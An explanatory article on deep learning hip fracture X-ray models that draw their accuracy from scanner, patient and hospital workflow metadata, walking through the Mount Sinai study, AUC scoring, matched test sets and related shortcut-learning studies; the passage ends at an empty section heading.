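# Hip fracture X-ray models that rely on scanner, patient and hospital workflow data

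## How hip fractures are found on X-rays and how detection models are scored

A hip fracture detection model is a computer program that takes an X-ray of the hip and returns a score for how likely a fracture is. Researchers build these models from archived hospital X-rays, which also contain information about the scanner, the patient and the hospital's routine. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) reported that a model trained on images from the Mount Sinai Health System in New York got most of its accuracy from this information.

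### The injury and the harm from delay

A hip fracture, or proximal femoral fracture, is a break at the top of the thigh bone (femur), near the pelvis. The usual cause is a fall. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Hip Fracture Clinical Care Standard* (2023) puts the average patient's age in Australia and New Zealand at 82. For fractures in 2020, it reports an adjusted death rate within a year of 22.1% in Australia and 27.6% in New Zealand. Frailty that preceded the fall accounts for part of these death rates. The National Hip Fracture Database's *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports more than 72,000 patients a year across England, Wales, Jersey and Northern Ireland, who fill about one in 30 hospital beds.

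Most patients need an operation, and guidelines set time limits for it. The Australian standard calls for surgery within 36 hours of arrival. NICE's *Hip fracture* (2011), the guideline for the English health service, recommends it on the day of admission or the day after. The harm caused by waiting is hard to measure because the sickest patients often wait longest while doctors stabilise them. To address this, King, Wakefield and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Capacity-Related Delay to Hip Fracture Surgery on Mortality*, excluded patients at one UK teaching hospital whose surgery doctors had postponed for medical reasons. Of the excluded patients, 13% died within 30 days, compared with 4.5% of those who waited only because no operating theatre was free. The researchers then matched 955 patients who had waited more than 36 hours for lack of capacity with 955 similar patients who had not.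 Thirty-day mortality was 5.2% in the delayed group and 3.1% in the other. Shortening an already short wait may make little difference. *Hip fracture surgery within 24 hours* found no significant difference in one-year mortality between shorter and longer waits under a strict 24-hour policy.

*Occult fractures of the proximal femur* points out that doctors may mistake a hip fracture for a soft-tissue injury and let the patient walk on it. The broken ends may then shift or fail to heal.

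### Fractures that do not show on a plain X-ray

Staff take an X-ray first because it is quick and a portable machine lets them do it without moving the patient. But an X-ray shows a three-dimensional bone as a flat image, and a crack whose edges have stayed together may leave no visible line. Doctors call such a fracture occult. Estimates of the share of hip fractures that are occult range from 2% to 10%. Emergency departments often take only one frontal view, so the reader has no second angle to check.

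Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) can show the swelling that a break causes inside the bone marrow, and *Radiographically Occult and Subtle Fractures* reports that these signs appear several weeks before anything changes on an X-ray. NICE therefore recommends MRI when doctors still suspect a fracture after an X-ray shows none, or computed tomography (CT) if MRI is unavailable within 24 hours. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Appropriateness Criteria Acute Hip Pain* (2024) accepts either scan but tends to favour CT because it is faster. However, CT misses some fractures. One pooled analysis cited in the criteria found that CT detected 79% of the fractures hidden on X-ray, and another found 94%.

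The same document reports that of 2,835 patients with a suspected fracture and a negative X-ray, 39% had a fracture that needed surgery. This is consistent with the estimate of 2% to 10%, which is a share of all hip fractures, because the 39% is a share of only those patients whom doctors still suspected enough to study further. Clinical suspicion therefore provides a great deal of information that the X-ray lacks.

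Radiologists also overlook visible fractures. Badgeley and colleagues note that fractures are the most commonly missed diagnosis on X-rays of the spine and limbs, mostly because the reader fails to notice them. A detection model might catch these missed fractures.

### From the fall to the report

An invented patient, a woman of 82, falls in her kitchen and cannot stand. An ambulance brings her to the emergency department, where her record begins with her age, sex, fall and pain. These details and body mass index are the patient traits that the Mount Sinai researchers collected. Everything else they collected describes how the hospital ordered, took and read the X-ray, and these items are called hospital process variables here. The two groups together are the image's metadata.

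Each step in taking and reading a hip X-ray adds process variables to the record. The first is the department, which is recorded when the patient arrives. A doctor then orders a hip X-ray and marks the order as a priority, and a waiting time starts from the time of the order. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine's audit, *National Quality Improvement Project National Report 2020/21* (2022), put the mean time to X-ray at 103 minutes across 13,949 cases in 159 UK emergency departments. A technician positions the patient and takes the image, which adds the technician's identity, the date, the scanner's make and model, the radiation dose and the side of the body. A radiologist then gives a first interpretation and later a final one, which adds the radiologist's name and two more waiting times. *Pre op Hip Fracture Management in ED* (2022) reports that the median time from triage to a clinician's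 review of the X-ray was two and a half hours at one Canadian hospital.

A man of 60 whose hip has ached for months has a weekday appointment at an outpatient clinic, a routine order, and perhaps a different scanner in a different building. His X-ray may also show the hip in a different position, because he doesn't need a precaution meant for suspected fractures. For those, the American College of Radiology prefers a side view taken across the table, because the common "frog-leg" position, with the knee bent outwards, can displace a broken bone.

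The two routes differ because someone suspected a fracture in one case and not in the other, and such suspicions are often right. Relias Media's *Multidisciplinary Program Accelerates Care, Boosting Outcomes for Hip Fracture Patients* describes a programme that X-rays patients with a high suspicion of hip fracture first, so being moved up the queue is itself evidence of a fracture. Fracture rates also vary with the department patients come from. *Detecting hip fractures with radiologist-level performance using deep neural networks* (Gale, Carneiro and colleagues, 2017), which used data from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, found fractures in 19% of the emergency patients in its test set, but in only about 12% of patients in the sets that also contained inpatients and outpatients.

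The same thing happens with laboratory tests. Badgeley and colleagues cite a study by Agniel and colleagues in which, for 68% of the tests associated with patients' deaths, the timing of the order predicted death better than the result did. Timing is informative because a doctor who orders a blood test at three in the morning is usually worried about the patient.

Only some process variables can affect the image directly. The scanner, for example, can change its contrast, its grain or the markers at the edge of the film. The time a radiologist takes to write the report has no effect on the image, which already exists by then. A model may still be able to predict that time from the image, because urgent cases tend to go through particular rooms and machines and also tend to be read faster.

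### What a model learns from

Hospitals store X-rays as DICOM files, each containing the image and a header with fields describing how the machine acquired it. The Mount Sinai researchers took acquisition details from these headers. They took demographics and reading times from tables in a database of radiologists' reports, and symptoms from the database's free text. An image-only model receives just the pixels, so anything it learns about the scanner or the patient must come from them.

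Most such models are convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A CNN slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the grid of pixel brightnesses. Each filter produces a map of where one simple pattern occurs, such as an edge. Further layers repeat the operation on those maps, combining edges into shapes, and a final layer weighs the results into a single score. During training, software compares each image's score with the correct answer, called the label, and adjusts the numbers in the network to reduce the error. Nobody specifies what a fracture looks like, so the network can learn any pattern that reduces the error, including a dark line through the neck of the femur or the image grain of a scanner in the emergency department.

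Rereading tens of thousands of X-rays by hand is slow, so researchers commonly take the labels from the reports that radiologists wrote at the time. For the Mount Sinai images, people labelled a subset of reports as "acute fracture" or "no acute fracture", and a language-processing program trained on that subset labelled the rest. A report that mentioned no fracture counted as a negative. Radiologists often had several views and knew the patient's history, so a report may record a fracture that a particular image does not show. In Adelaide, radiologists often finalised reports several hours after the X-ray, so they could look at follow-up scans first. When an image labelled "fracture" shows no visible break, only other traces in the image can bring the model's score closer to the label.

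### How researchers score a model

Suppose a model scores 1,000 X-rays, of which 100 show a fracture. The counts below are invented, and for simplicity the model gives only three different scores.

| Model's score | X-rays with a fracture | X-rays without a fracture |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 90 |
| Middle | 30 | 180 |
| Low | 10 | 630 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

Prevalence is the share of images with a fracture, here 10%. Someone has to choose an operating point, the score above which the model classifies an image as a fracture. If only high scores count as fractures, the model catches 60 of the 100 fractures, a sensitivity of 60%, and clears 810 of the 900 other images, a specificity of 90%. If middle scores count as well, sensitivity rises to 90% and specificity falls to 70%, with 270 false alarms instead of 90. Badgeley and colleagues chose their operating point by Youden's method, which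 takes the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. In the table, the second option has the higher sum, 160 compared with 150.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) can be calculated without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen fracture image scores higher than a randomly chosen image without a fracture, with a tie counting as half. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. The fracture image scores higher in 67,500 of them and ties in 17,100, so the AUC is (67,500 + 8,550) / 90,000, or 0.845. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1.0.

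Prevalence does not affect the AUC, but it strongly affects how likely an alarm is to be real, which matters to anyone who has to act on one. If only high scores count as alarms, 60 of the 150 alarms in the table are real, or 40%. At a prevalence of 3%, as in the Mount Sinai study, the same sensitivity and specificity would make about 16% of alarms real. In a test set that is half fractures, 86% would be real.

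The AUC does depend on which fracture-free images are in the test. If the rows of the table were renamed "emergency department", "hospital ward" and "outpatient clinic", a program that scored each image by department alone would produce the same counts and the same AUC of 0.845. But it could not tell the 60 emergency patients with a fracture from the 90 without, because all 150 would get the same score.

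### Readable, used and depended upon

In that example, the department is a confounder, a variable associated with both the image's appearance and the presence of a fracture. Illness was similarly a confounder in the surgery figures, because it both delayed operations and raised the risk of death. The pixel pattern that identifies the department is a shortcut, meaning a pattern that predicts the label in the available data but is not a sign of the disease.

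The presence of a confounder does not by itself show that a model is worthless. Reaching that conclusion involves three separate claims, the first of which is that the variable can be read from the image. Researchers can establish this by training a separate model to predict, say, the scanner from the pixels. If that model succeeds, the image contains the information, but the result does not show whether or how a fracture model uses it.

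Saying that a fracture model uses a variable is a stronger claim than saying the variable can be recognised from the image. It means that the fracture score would change if the variable's effect on the image changed while the bone stayed the same. A scanner may leave a recognisable grain on every image without affecting the fracture score.

An even stronger claim is that the model's accuracy depends on the variable, meaning that it ranks fractures worse once the variable no longer separates fracture images from the others. A model could use the variable without depending on it, for example by slightly raising the score of every emergency patient while still finding nearly all the fractures from the bone. Researchers can test for dependence with a matched test set, in which the fracture-free images have similar metadata to the fracture images. The department-only program above would drop to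 0.5 on such a test.

Researchers have tested two hip fracture models this way. Badgeley and colleagues built the Mount Sinai model from about 23,600 hip X-rays of emergency patients, inpatients and outpatients, taken between 2008 and 2016. Its AUC was 0.78 on ordinary test images and 0.52, no better than chance, on images matched for patient traits and hospital process variables.

Gale and colleagues built the Adelaide model from a decade of pelvic X-rays at the Royal Adelaide Hospital and reported an AUC of 0.994 on emergency patients. Badgeley and colleagues later ran a separate matched test on the model, with fewer recorded variables to match on, and its AUC stayed at 0.99.

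## Experiments that predict scanner, patient and workflow data from the image

Badgeley and colleagues first tested how much of an X-ray's metadata a program could recover from the pixels. They fitted 20 models to the same images: one for fracture, five for patient traits and 14 for hospital process variables. All 20 did better than chance, and the best one distinguished two scanners almost without error.

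### The images and the targets

The researchers collected 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients, and 779 of the images (3%) had a fracture label. The label covered any fracture reported in the image, not just in the hip. The images came from twelve machines made by four manufacturers (Fujifilm, GE, Konica and Philips). About 7,900 were from the emergency department, 4,200 from inpatients and 3,400 from outpatients. The records named no department for about 8,000 others, a third of the total.

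After exclusions, the training set contained 17,587 images, including 572 with a fracture, and the test set contained 5,970, including 207 with a fracture. All of a patient's images were in the same set, so that no model could score well by recognising a hip from the training set.

Most of the metadata had many possible values, but the main analysis needed two groups for each target. The researchers split continuous variables such as age and waiting time at the median, and grouped days of the week into weekdays and weekends. For most other variables with several categories, including the scanner model, they kept the two most common values and dropped the rest. The scanner test therefore involved telling apart only two of the twelve scanners the hospitals used.

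Some of the patient traits also depend on how staff filled in the order. Software searched the stated reason for the X-ray for "fall" or "pain". Patients with a fracture were more likely to have a fall recorded but, although broken hips usually hurt, less likely to have pain recorded. This is probably because a doctor who has written "fall" sees no need to add "pain", while "hip pain" is the usual reason for X-raying someone with arthritis.

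### From an X-ray to ten numbers

The researchers first shrank each X-ray to 299 × 299 pixels, adding padding where needed. An image 3,000 pixels wide would keep about one pixel in a hundred, so a fine crack could disappear. They also rescaled the brightness of every image to the same average and spread. This removed differences in overall brightness and contrast, so a model that recognises a scanner must rely on something else.

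The researchers then passed the small image through Inception-v3, a CNN already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They removed its last layer, which sorts photographs into categories, and used the output of the layer before it, which is 2,048 pattern maps, each an 8 × 8 grid. They averaged each map to get a single number, called a feature, that measures how strongly the pattern is present but not where it is.

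Principal component analysis then reduced the 2,048 features to ten numbers, called principal components. Each component is a weighted sum of the features. The first component's weights make its value vary as much as possible from image to image. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Together, the ten components captured 68% of the variation in the features.

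Finally, the researchers fitted a logistic regression for each target:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + … + b₁₀z₁₀

Here p is the predicted probability of, say, a fracture, and z₁ to z₁₀ are the image's values on the ten components. Fitting chooses b₀ to b₁₀ to make the predictions match the labels as closely as possible. All 20 image models used the same ten components, but each had its own values of b₀ to b₁₀.

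The network kept the filters it had learned from photographs and was not retrained on X-rays. The researchers accepted this simplification because they wanted to compare many models quickly, not build the best possible fracture detector. They call the last stage "fine-tuning", although that term often means adjusting a network's filters to new images.

### How well the models predicted each target

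Scores were highest for predicting the scanner and its manufacturer. The table also gives the scores for fracture and for order priority, the next best metadata target.

| Target | Groups compared | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner model | Two commonest models | 1.00 | 1.00–1.00 |
| Scanner manufacturer | Two commonest manufacturers | 0.98 | 0.98–0.99 |
| Order priority | Marked as a priority or not | 0.79 | 0.77–0.80 |
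| Fracture | Reported or not | 0.78 | 0.74–0.81 |

For all 20 targets, the confidence interval lay entirely above 0.5. Differences in the number of available images did not explain why some targets scored higher than others. In a separate analysis of eight continuous variables, the year of the X-ray was the best predicted. The predictions accounted for 39% of the variation in the year, possibly because the hospitals replaced machines between 2008 and 2016.

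An AUC of 0.78 for fracture is modest. According to the results table in the 2018 preprint by Badgeley and colleagues, the model detected 153 of the 207 fractures in the test set at its chosen operating point. It also raised 1,480 false alarms, so about one in eleven of its alarms was a real fracture.

Order priority could therefore be predicted from the image about as well as fracture, although priority is not itself visible in an X-ray. As with reading times, the model must have relied on something associated with priority, and the scanner is an obvious candidate. Suppose scanners A and B each took 100 images, and doctors had marked 80 of A's orders as a priority but only 40 of B's. A model that recognised only the scanner would reach an AUC of 0.71 for priority. It would also beat chance on the department, the technician and anything else that differed between the two machines. Many of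 the 20 successes could therefore come from a few strong traces in the image rather than a separate trace for each.

The researchers used Fisher's exact test to compare the fracture rate between the two groups of each variable, to find which variables were associated with fracture and so could be confounders. The test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the variable were unrelated to fracture. That probability was below 5% for 15 of the 19 patient and hospital process variables. The other four were associated with fracture on at least one scanner when the researchers tested each scanner separately. This result is weaker because testing four variables on several scanners will occasionally produce an association by chance.

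Statistical significance is also a poor measure of how strong these associations are. With more than 23,000 images, even slight differences are significant, and the test treats the images as independent although the average patient contributed between two and three. A model that received the hospital process variables but no image gives a better indication. Its AUC for fracture was 0.89, well above the image model's.

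### The scanner as the largest source of variation

The researchers also examined the 2,048 features with t-SNE, a method that uses no labels and plots each image as a point on a flat map, with similar images close together. The points clustered by scanner. Within each scanner, they formed smaller clusters according to whether the image showed the left hip, the right hip or both.

Maps of this kind can make groups look more separate than they are, so the principal components provide a firmer measure. Of all the recorded variables, scanner model was the best predictor of the first component, with an R-squared of 0.59. This means that scanner model accounted for 59% of the variation in that component, not 59% of all the differences between images. Scanner model was also the best predictor of eight of the first ten components.

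These ten components were the fracture model's only inputs. Principal component analysis selects the components that capture the most variation between images, whether or not that variation matters medically. A change of scanner can alter every pixel of an image, whereas a fracture alters a small patch of bone, so the ten components were likely to keep information about the scanner and probably lost some information about fractures. The gap between 1.00 for the scanner and 0.78 for fracture therefore partly reflects this processing, and it might be smaller for a network trained on full-sized hip X-rays.

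### How a scanner can leave a trace

X-ray detectors, which turn the rays that pass through the body into an electrical signal, differ in sharpness and noise. Software then adjusts contrast, sharpens edges and suppresses grain, using settings that vary between manufacturers. The machine may write text into the image, and staff may place a metal marker beside the patient to show left or right. Departments can also differ in how tightly they frame the body. Each of these features could identify a machine or hospital, but researchers have confirmed this for only some of them.

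The most concrete evidence comes from chest X-rays. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied 158,323 of them from Mount Sinai, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network of hospitals in Indiana. It trained a CNN to identify the source of each image and mapped which parts of the image contributed most to the prediction. The metal side markers that technicians place in the corner had a particularly strong influence.

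At Mount Sinai, a model by Zech and colleagues perfectly separated portable X-rays taken in the emergency department from those taken on the wards. The emergency department used Fujifilm machines and the wards used Konica Minolta ones. The hospital's archive held the Fujifilm images with the greyscale inverted, so that air looked white, and with distinctive text about the side of the body and the portable scanner. The researchers noticed these differences only when they later looked through the images by hand.

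Markers and text may not fully explain how the model identified an image's source. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. They suggested that differences in acquisition, processing or file compression might affect the whole image, but they did not test these possibilities separately. The regional result is also less clear-cut because each region in a CNN's final layer draws on a much wider area of the original image, which may include a marker.

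Dack and Dai (2025) offer better evidence that the trace is spread across the image in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*. They trained networks to identify which of four public chest X-ray collections an image came from, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. Their best network scored 99.3% even on images cropped to the lungs with the top corners blacked out. It still scored 62.5% when they randomly shuffled all the pixels in each image, which destroys the anatomy, the texture and any marker and leaves only the number of pixels at each brightness. When they shuffled whole patches instead, which preserves the texture inside each patch, the score was 97.8%.

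Shrinking the images did little to hide their source. The score was 93.7% at 32 × 32 pixels, far smaller than the hip images in the Mount Sinai study. Identifying the source therefore probably does not require fine detector grain, most of which would average out at that size.

Dack and Dai conclude that brightness and texture drive the effect and that anatomical structure is largely irrelevant. The second conclusion is hard to accept because one of their own networks scored 88.6% from organ outlines alone. The left lung fills about 12% of the average image in one collection and 17% in another, which suggests differences in framing or in the patients' build. The four collections came from different hospitals and in different file formats, so the study cannot isolate the scanner's contribution.

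A study of ordinary cameras helps to explain how a network trained only on photographs can tell X-ray machines apart. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) fitted a linear classifier to the features of existing networks without changing the networks themselves, much as in the Mount Sinai pipeline. The classifier predicted camera settings well above chance, even with 95% of each photograph masked to hide its subject. Features intended for recognising objects evidently also carry information about how a camera made the picture.

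The features of the hip X-rays that reveal the scanner remain unknown. Badgeley and colleagues did not link their scanner result to particular pixels. Some of these images also came from Fujifilm and Konica machines, so inverted greyscale or written text may have helped the model identify the scanner, but this is conjecture.

### Recognising hospitals and machines in other X-rays

A CNN by Zech and colleagues correctly identified the source hospital for 22,050 of 22,062 test images from the NIH and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Among portable X-rays taken within Mount Sinai, it assigned all 6,254 test images to the correct department. Knowing the hospital helps predict pneumonia, because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. A program that used only the hospital to predict pneumonia would have an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set.

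An image's source also matters in foundation models, which developers train once on large collections and others reuse unchanged. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) compared which chest X-rays 18 such models treated as similar. Agreement between the models depended more on the source collection and the angle of view than on the medical findings. This fits the Mount Sinai results, where images clustered by scanner and disease likewise accounted for only a minor part of the differences between images.

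Breast X-rays show the same effect. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) prepared images from three collections identically and removed labels and markers. A linear classifier on an unchanged network still separated the collections almost perfectly. However, only one collection consisted of scanned film, which made part of the task easy.

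Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained small CNNs to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, which no knee should reveal. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* gives the number of images as more than 25,000. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for refried beans.

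The place where staff took the X-ray probably explains part of this result. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same collection, identified the clinical centre from a knee X-ray with more than 95% accuracy. Patients and their outcomes differed between centres. If diets differed too, recognising the centre would help to predict them. Knees may also contain hints of sex, age and body weight, which are related to beer drinking, so equipment may not account for all of the 0.73.

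The researchers tried to remove such cues, such as differences between manufacturers and between sites, but the models still found other patterns to use. *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, published by Dartmouth Health, the researchers' own institution, describes these attempts as only marginally successful. The models could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken, as the Mount Sinai models could.

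A CNN predicted beer drinking from knee X-rays with an AUC of 0.73, although the knee does not show whether a patient drinks beer. A model can therefore score in this range without detecting any sign of the condition it is supposed to find, so the Mount Sinai fracture result, an AUC of 0.78, does not prove that the model learned to find broken bones even some of the time.

### From readable to used

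In a passage that Health Imaging quotes, Hill and his co-authors wrote that a model's ability to learn a variable "merely establishes potential" for a model with a different task. The same limit applies to the 20 Mount Sinai models, which shared their inputs but not their weights.

Suppose an image had only two components, one reflecting the scanner's grain and the other a gap in the bone. A regression predicting the scanner would put all its weight on the grain and could reach an AUC of 1.00. A regression predicting fracture could put all its weight on the gap, and its score would be the same whichever machine took the image. But if one machine took most of the fracture images, the fracture regression could rely entirely on the grain instead. The scanner regression's AUC would be 1.00 whether the fracture regression used the gap or the grain.

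Zech and colleagues also varied how strongly pneumonia was associated with the hospital. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% in each set while changing how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the CNN trained on that set had an AUC of 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on images from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 on images from Indiana.

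The rise is good evidence that the CNN was using the hospital to predict pneumonia, since the total number of cases had not changed. The fall is less certain because Indiana contributed only 39 pneumonia images and the confidence interval ran from 0.552 to 0.730. A model that had seen pneumonia almost exclusively at one hospital might also do worse elsewhere for other reasons.

The 20-target experiment involved no such change. It showed that information about the scanner, the order and the patient was available to the Mount Sinai fracture model, and that much of it was associated with fracture. The matched test sets were used to test whether the model's accuracy depended on this information.

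## Tests on fracture and non-fracture patients matched by metadata

To find out whether the Mount Sinai model's accuracy depended on metadata, Badgeley and colleagues tested the same model on a smaller test set. They kept all 207 fracture images but only about 200 of the 5,763 fracture-free images. When they chose fracture-free images whose metadata resembled that of the fracture images, the AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.52.

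The researchers could instead have tried to remove the scanner's traces from each X-ray. In a study of laboratory tests, researchers can easily separate the time of an order from the result because they are different entries in the record. An X-ray mixes information about the scanner and the patient's condition in the same pixels, and nobody knew which pixels contained traces of the scanner. Matching the controls by metadata avoids this problem because it requires only the records.

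### How matching removes the benefit of a shortcut

Suppose scanners A and B each took 1,000 hip X-rays, with fractures in 100 of A's and 10 of B's. A model that recognises only the scanner would give every image from A the same high score and every image from B the same low one.

| Scanner | Fracture images | All controls | Matched controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 900 | 100 |
| B | 10 | 990 | 10 |
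| Total | 110 | 1,890 | 110 |

With all the controls, there are 110 × 1,890 = 207,900 pairs of a fracture image and a control. The fracture image scores higher in the 99,000 pairs that combine a fracture from scanner A with a control from scanner B, and ties in the 99,900 pairs where both images come from the same scanner. Ties count as half, so the AUC is (99,000 + 49,950) / 207,900, or 0.72, although the model has no information about any bone.

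Drawing 110 controls at random would give about 52 from A and 58 from B, and the AUC would stay near 0.72.

If the controls instead come from the two scanners in the same ratio as the fractures, 100 from A and 10 from B, the fracture image scores higher in 1,000 of the 12,100 pairs, lower in 1,000 and the same in 10,100. The AUC is (1,000 + 5,050) / 12,100, or exactly 0.50. Half the images from each scanner now show a fracture, so knowing the scanner no longer helps to predict one.

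A model that detected broken bone would have the same AUC with any of these sets of controls. If it gave a high score to 70% of fracture images and 10% of control images, whichever machine took them, its AUC would be 0.80 with each set.

In *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022) tried a method based on the same principle on simulated data with a known right answer. Accuracy on a balanced test set dropped to chance when the simulated signal predicted the target only through a confounder, but stayed above chance when the signal also had a direct link to the target.

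In brain scan studies too, some models still worked on balanced test sets and others failed. Older people move more in the scanner, so a model that estimates age from a scan might only be measuring movement. In one collection of scans, the average error rose only from 6.2 to 6.5 years on test sets where movement no longer tracked age. But predictions of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, were no longer significantly better than chance once the researchers balanced the test set for age.

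### Finding the nearest control

Because the Mount Sinai researchers had many variables to match, they used Gower's method, which gives any two patients a distance between 0 and 1. A category such as sex or scanner contributes 0 if it is the same for both patients and 1 if it differs. A number such as age contributes the difference between the patients' values divided by the range of that variable in the data. The distance is the average of these contributions.

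In an invented example, the fracture patient is a woman of 82 with a body mass index of 24, whose record mentions a fall but no pain. Ages in the data span 80 years and body mass index spans 40 points. One possible control is a woman of 74 with an index of 28 and the same entries for fall and pain. Age and body mass index contribute 0.1 each, so her distance from the patient is 0.2 / 5 = 0.04. Another woman has the patient's age and index, but her record mentions pain and no fall. Those two entries contribute 1 each, so her distance is 2 / 5 = 0.40, and the first woman is the better match despite the difference in age.

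The program matched each fracture image to the closest control not already used, so fracture images processed later could get a poor match. The scanner was also only one of the items averaged to measure closeness, so a control that was close overall might come from a different scanner.

After matching, the researchers tested again which variables were associated with fracture. The number of associations fell as they matched on more variables, and they report that none remained after full matching. However, the test could have missed weak associations, which are harder to detect in 411 images than in 5,970.

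### The fall from 0.78 to 0.52

The researchers built one set with random controls and three with matched controls. The table combines their AUCs with counts from the 2018 preprint by Badgeley and colleagues. "False alarms" is the share of controls that the model classified as fractures.

| How the researchers chose the controls | Controls | False alarms | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
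| Full test set | 5,763 | 26% | 0.78 | 0.74–0.81 |
| At random | 209 | 23% | 0.77 | 0.73–0.82 |
| Matched on age and sex | 198 | 34% | 0.76 | 0.71–0.81 |
| Matched on all patient traits | 209 | 45% | 0.67 | 0.62–0.72 |
| Matched on patient traits and hospital process variables | 204 | 63% | 0.52 | 0.46–0.58 |

The random set shows that using fewer controls did not cause the fall in AUC. The AUC fell because images without a reported fracture tended to get high scores if their metadata resembled a fracture patient's. At the same operating point, the false-alarm rate was 63% for the fully matched controls, compared with 26% for all controls. The model flagged 153 of the 207 fracture images in both the full test set and the fully matched one, because the fracture images and their scores were the same.

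Matching on age and sex alone would not have revealed the problem. It raised the average age in the test set from 61 to 75, but the AUC of 0.76 was not significantly different from the original 0.78. A research team that matched only on these two variables could reasonably have concluded that the model was finding fractures. Some earlier X-ray studies had matched only on demographics. Badgeley and colleagues also note that the largest public collections of medical images lacked scanner details and hospital process variables, so researchers using them could not have run the full test.

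The sequence does not show which variable mattered most. Adding body mass index, pain and falls to the matching lowered the AUC to 0.67, but it also happened to even out the odds of fracture between the two most common scanners. The researchers think this happened because hospitals send patients with different symptoms along different routes. Some or all of the drop could therefore have come from the scanner rather than from signs of these patient traits.

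The last step has the same difficulty, because it added all the hospital process variables at once and many of them overlap. If an emergency department has its own X-ray machine, matching on the department also matches on the machine. The researchers could have matched on one variable at a time, or on all but one, but neither could separate variables that nearly always go together. Chyzhyk and colleagues recommend balancing only the most influential confounder, because balancing many at once takes far more data. At Mount Sinai the scanner is the obvious candidate, since the image models recognised it almost perfectly, but the score of 0.52 does not show that it was the most influential.

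### Predicting fractures without the X-ray

The researchers also compared how well different kinds of information predicted fractures. They fitted separate regressions to the image, the patient traits, the hospital process variables and combinations of these, and tested them on the full test set. They left out information that was not yet available when the image was taken, such as how long the radiologist would take to read it.

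| Information given to the regression | AUC |
|---|---|
| Image | 0.78 |
| Patient traits | 0.79 |
| Image and patient traits | 0.86 |
| Patient traits and hospital process variables | 0.87 |
| Hospital process variables | 0.89 |
| All three | 0.91 |

According to the preprint, the regression that used patient traits and hospital process variables, without the X-ray, flagged 185 of the 207 fractures and raised 1,424 false alarms. The image model flagged 153 fractures and raised 1,480 false alarms. The metadata therefore contained more than enough information to account for the image model's accuracy.

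Adding the image to the hospital process variables did not improve the AUC (p = 0.97). This would be expected if the image features mostly repeated information already in those variables.

However, another comparison in the same table suggests that the image did add information. Adding it to patient traits and hospital process variables together raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.91, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. The extra information could have come from the fracture or from metadata missing from the records. For example, the records did not name a department for about a third of the images, but the pixels may still have contained traces of it.

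The regressions were also somewhat erratic. Hospital process variables scored 0.89 on their own but 0.87 with patient traits added, even though the second regression had more information. Differences of a few hundredths deserve little weight. In simulations, Chyzhyk and colleagues found that predicting the target from the confounder alone was an unreliable way to judge whether a model depended on the confounder, so the matched test is the stronger evidence.

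### Why this model may not have learned to find fractures

Badgeley and colleagues had only 572 fracture images in their training set, and they suggest that this shortage may have led the model to rely on metadata.

The number alone is probably not a sufficient explanation. They cite work on enlarged hearts in which a classifier did poorly with fewer than 50 positive examples but stopped improving at about 200. *Proximal femur fracture detection on plain radiography via feature pyramid networks* describes a hip fracture detector built and evaluated with only 823 X-rays, from 150 fracture patients and 362 controls. It reached 95% sensitivity and 94% specificity. The comparison is limited because that model was designed to locate fractures as well as detect them, and high accuracy does not rule out shortcuts.

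The image processing is a more convincing explanation. It used small images, filters not retrained on X-rays, and only ten numbers per image, so it could easily have lost signs of a fracture but kept information about the scanner.

These objections help explain why the model relied on metadata but do not cast doubt on whether it did. If the processing had destroyed every sign of a fracture, an AUC of 0.78 would show how well an image model can predict fractures from metadata alone.

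The finding is limited to this model. A network trained on large images of the hip joint and more fractures might well learn to recognise broken bone. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, found that models' reliance on shortcuts varied with the degree of confounding in their training data. The same network could therefore behave differently if it were trained on data from a hospital where the scanner had little to do with who had a fracture.

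*Who Is the Surgeon Now*, a review of AI in orthopaedics, calls the hip fracture result the "canonical example" of hidden shortcuts and argues that the risk extends across the specialty. The warning is reasonable, but the experiment tested one deliberately simple model from one health system, and its results don't show how common the problem is.

### Errors in the labels and the metadata

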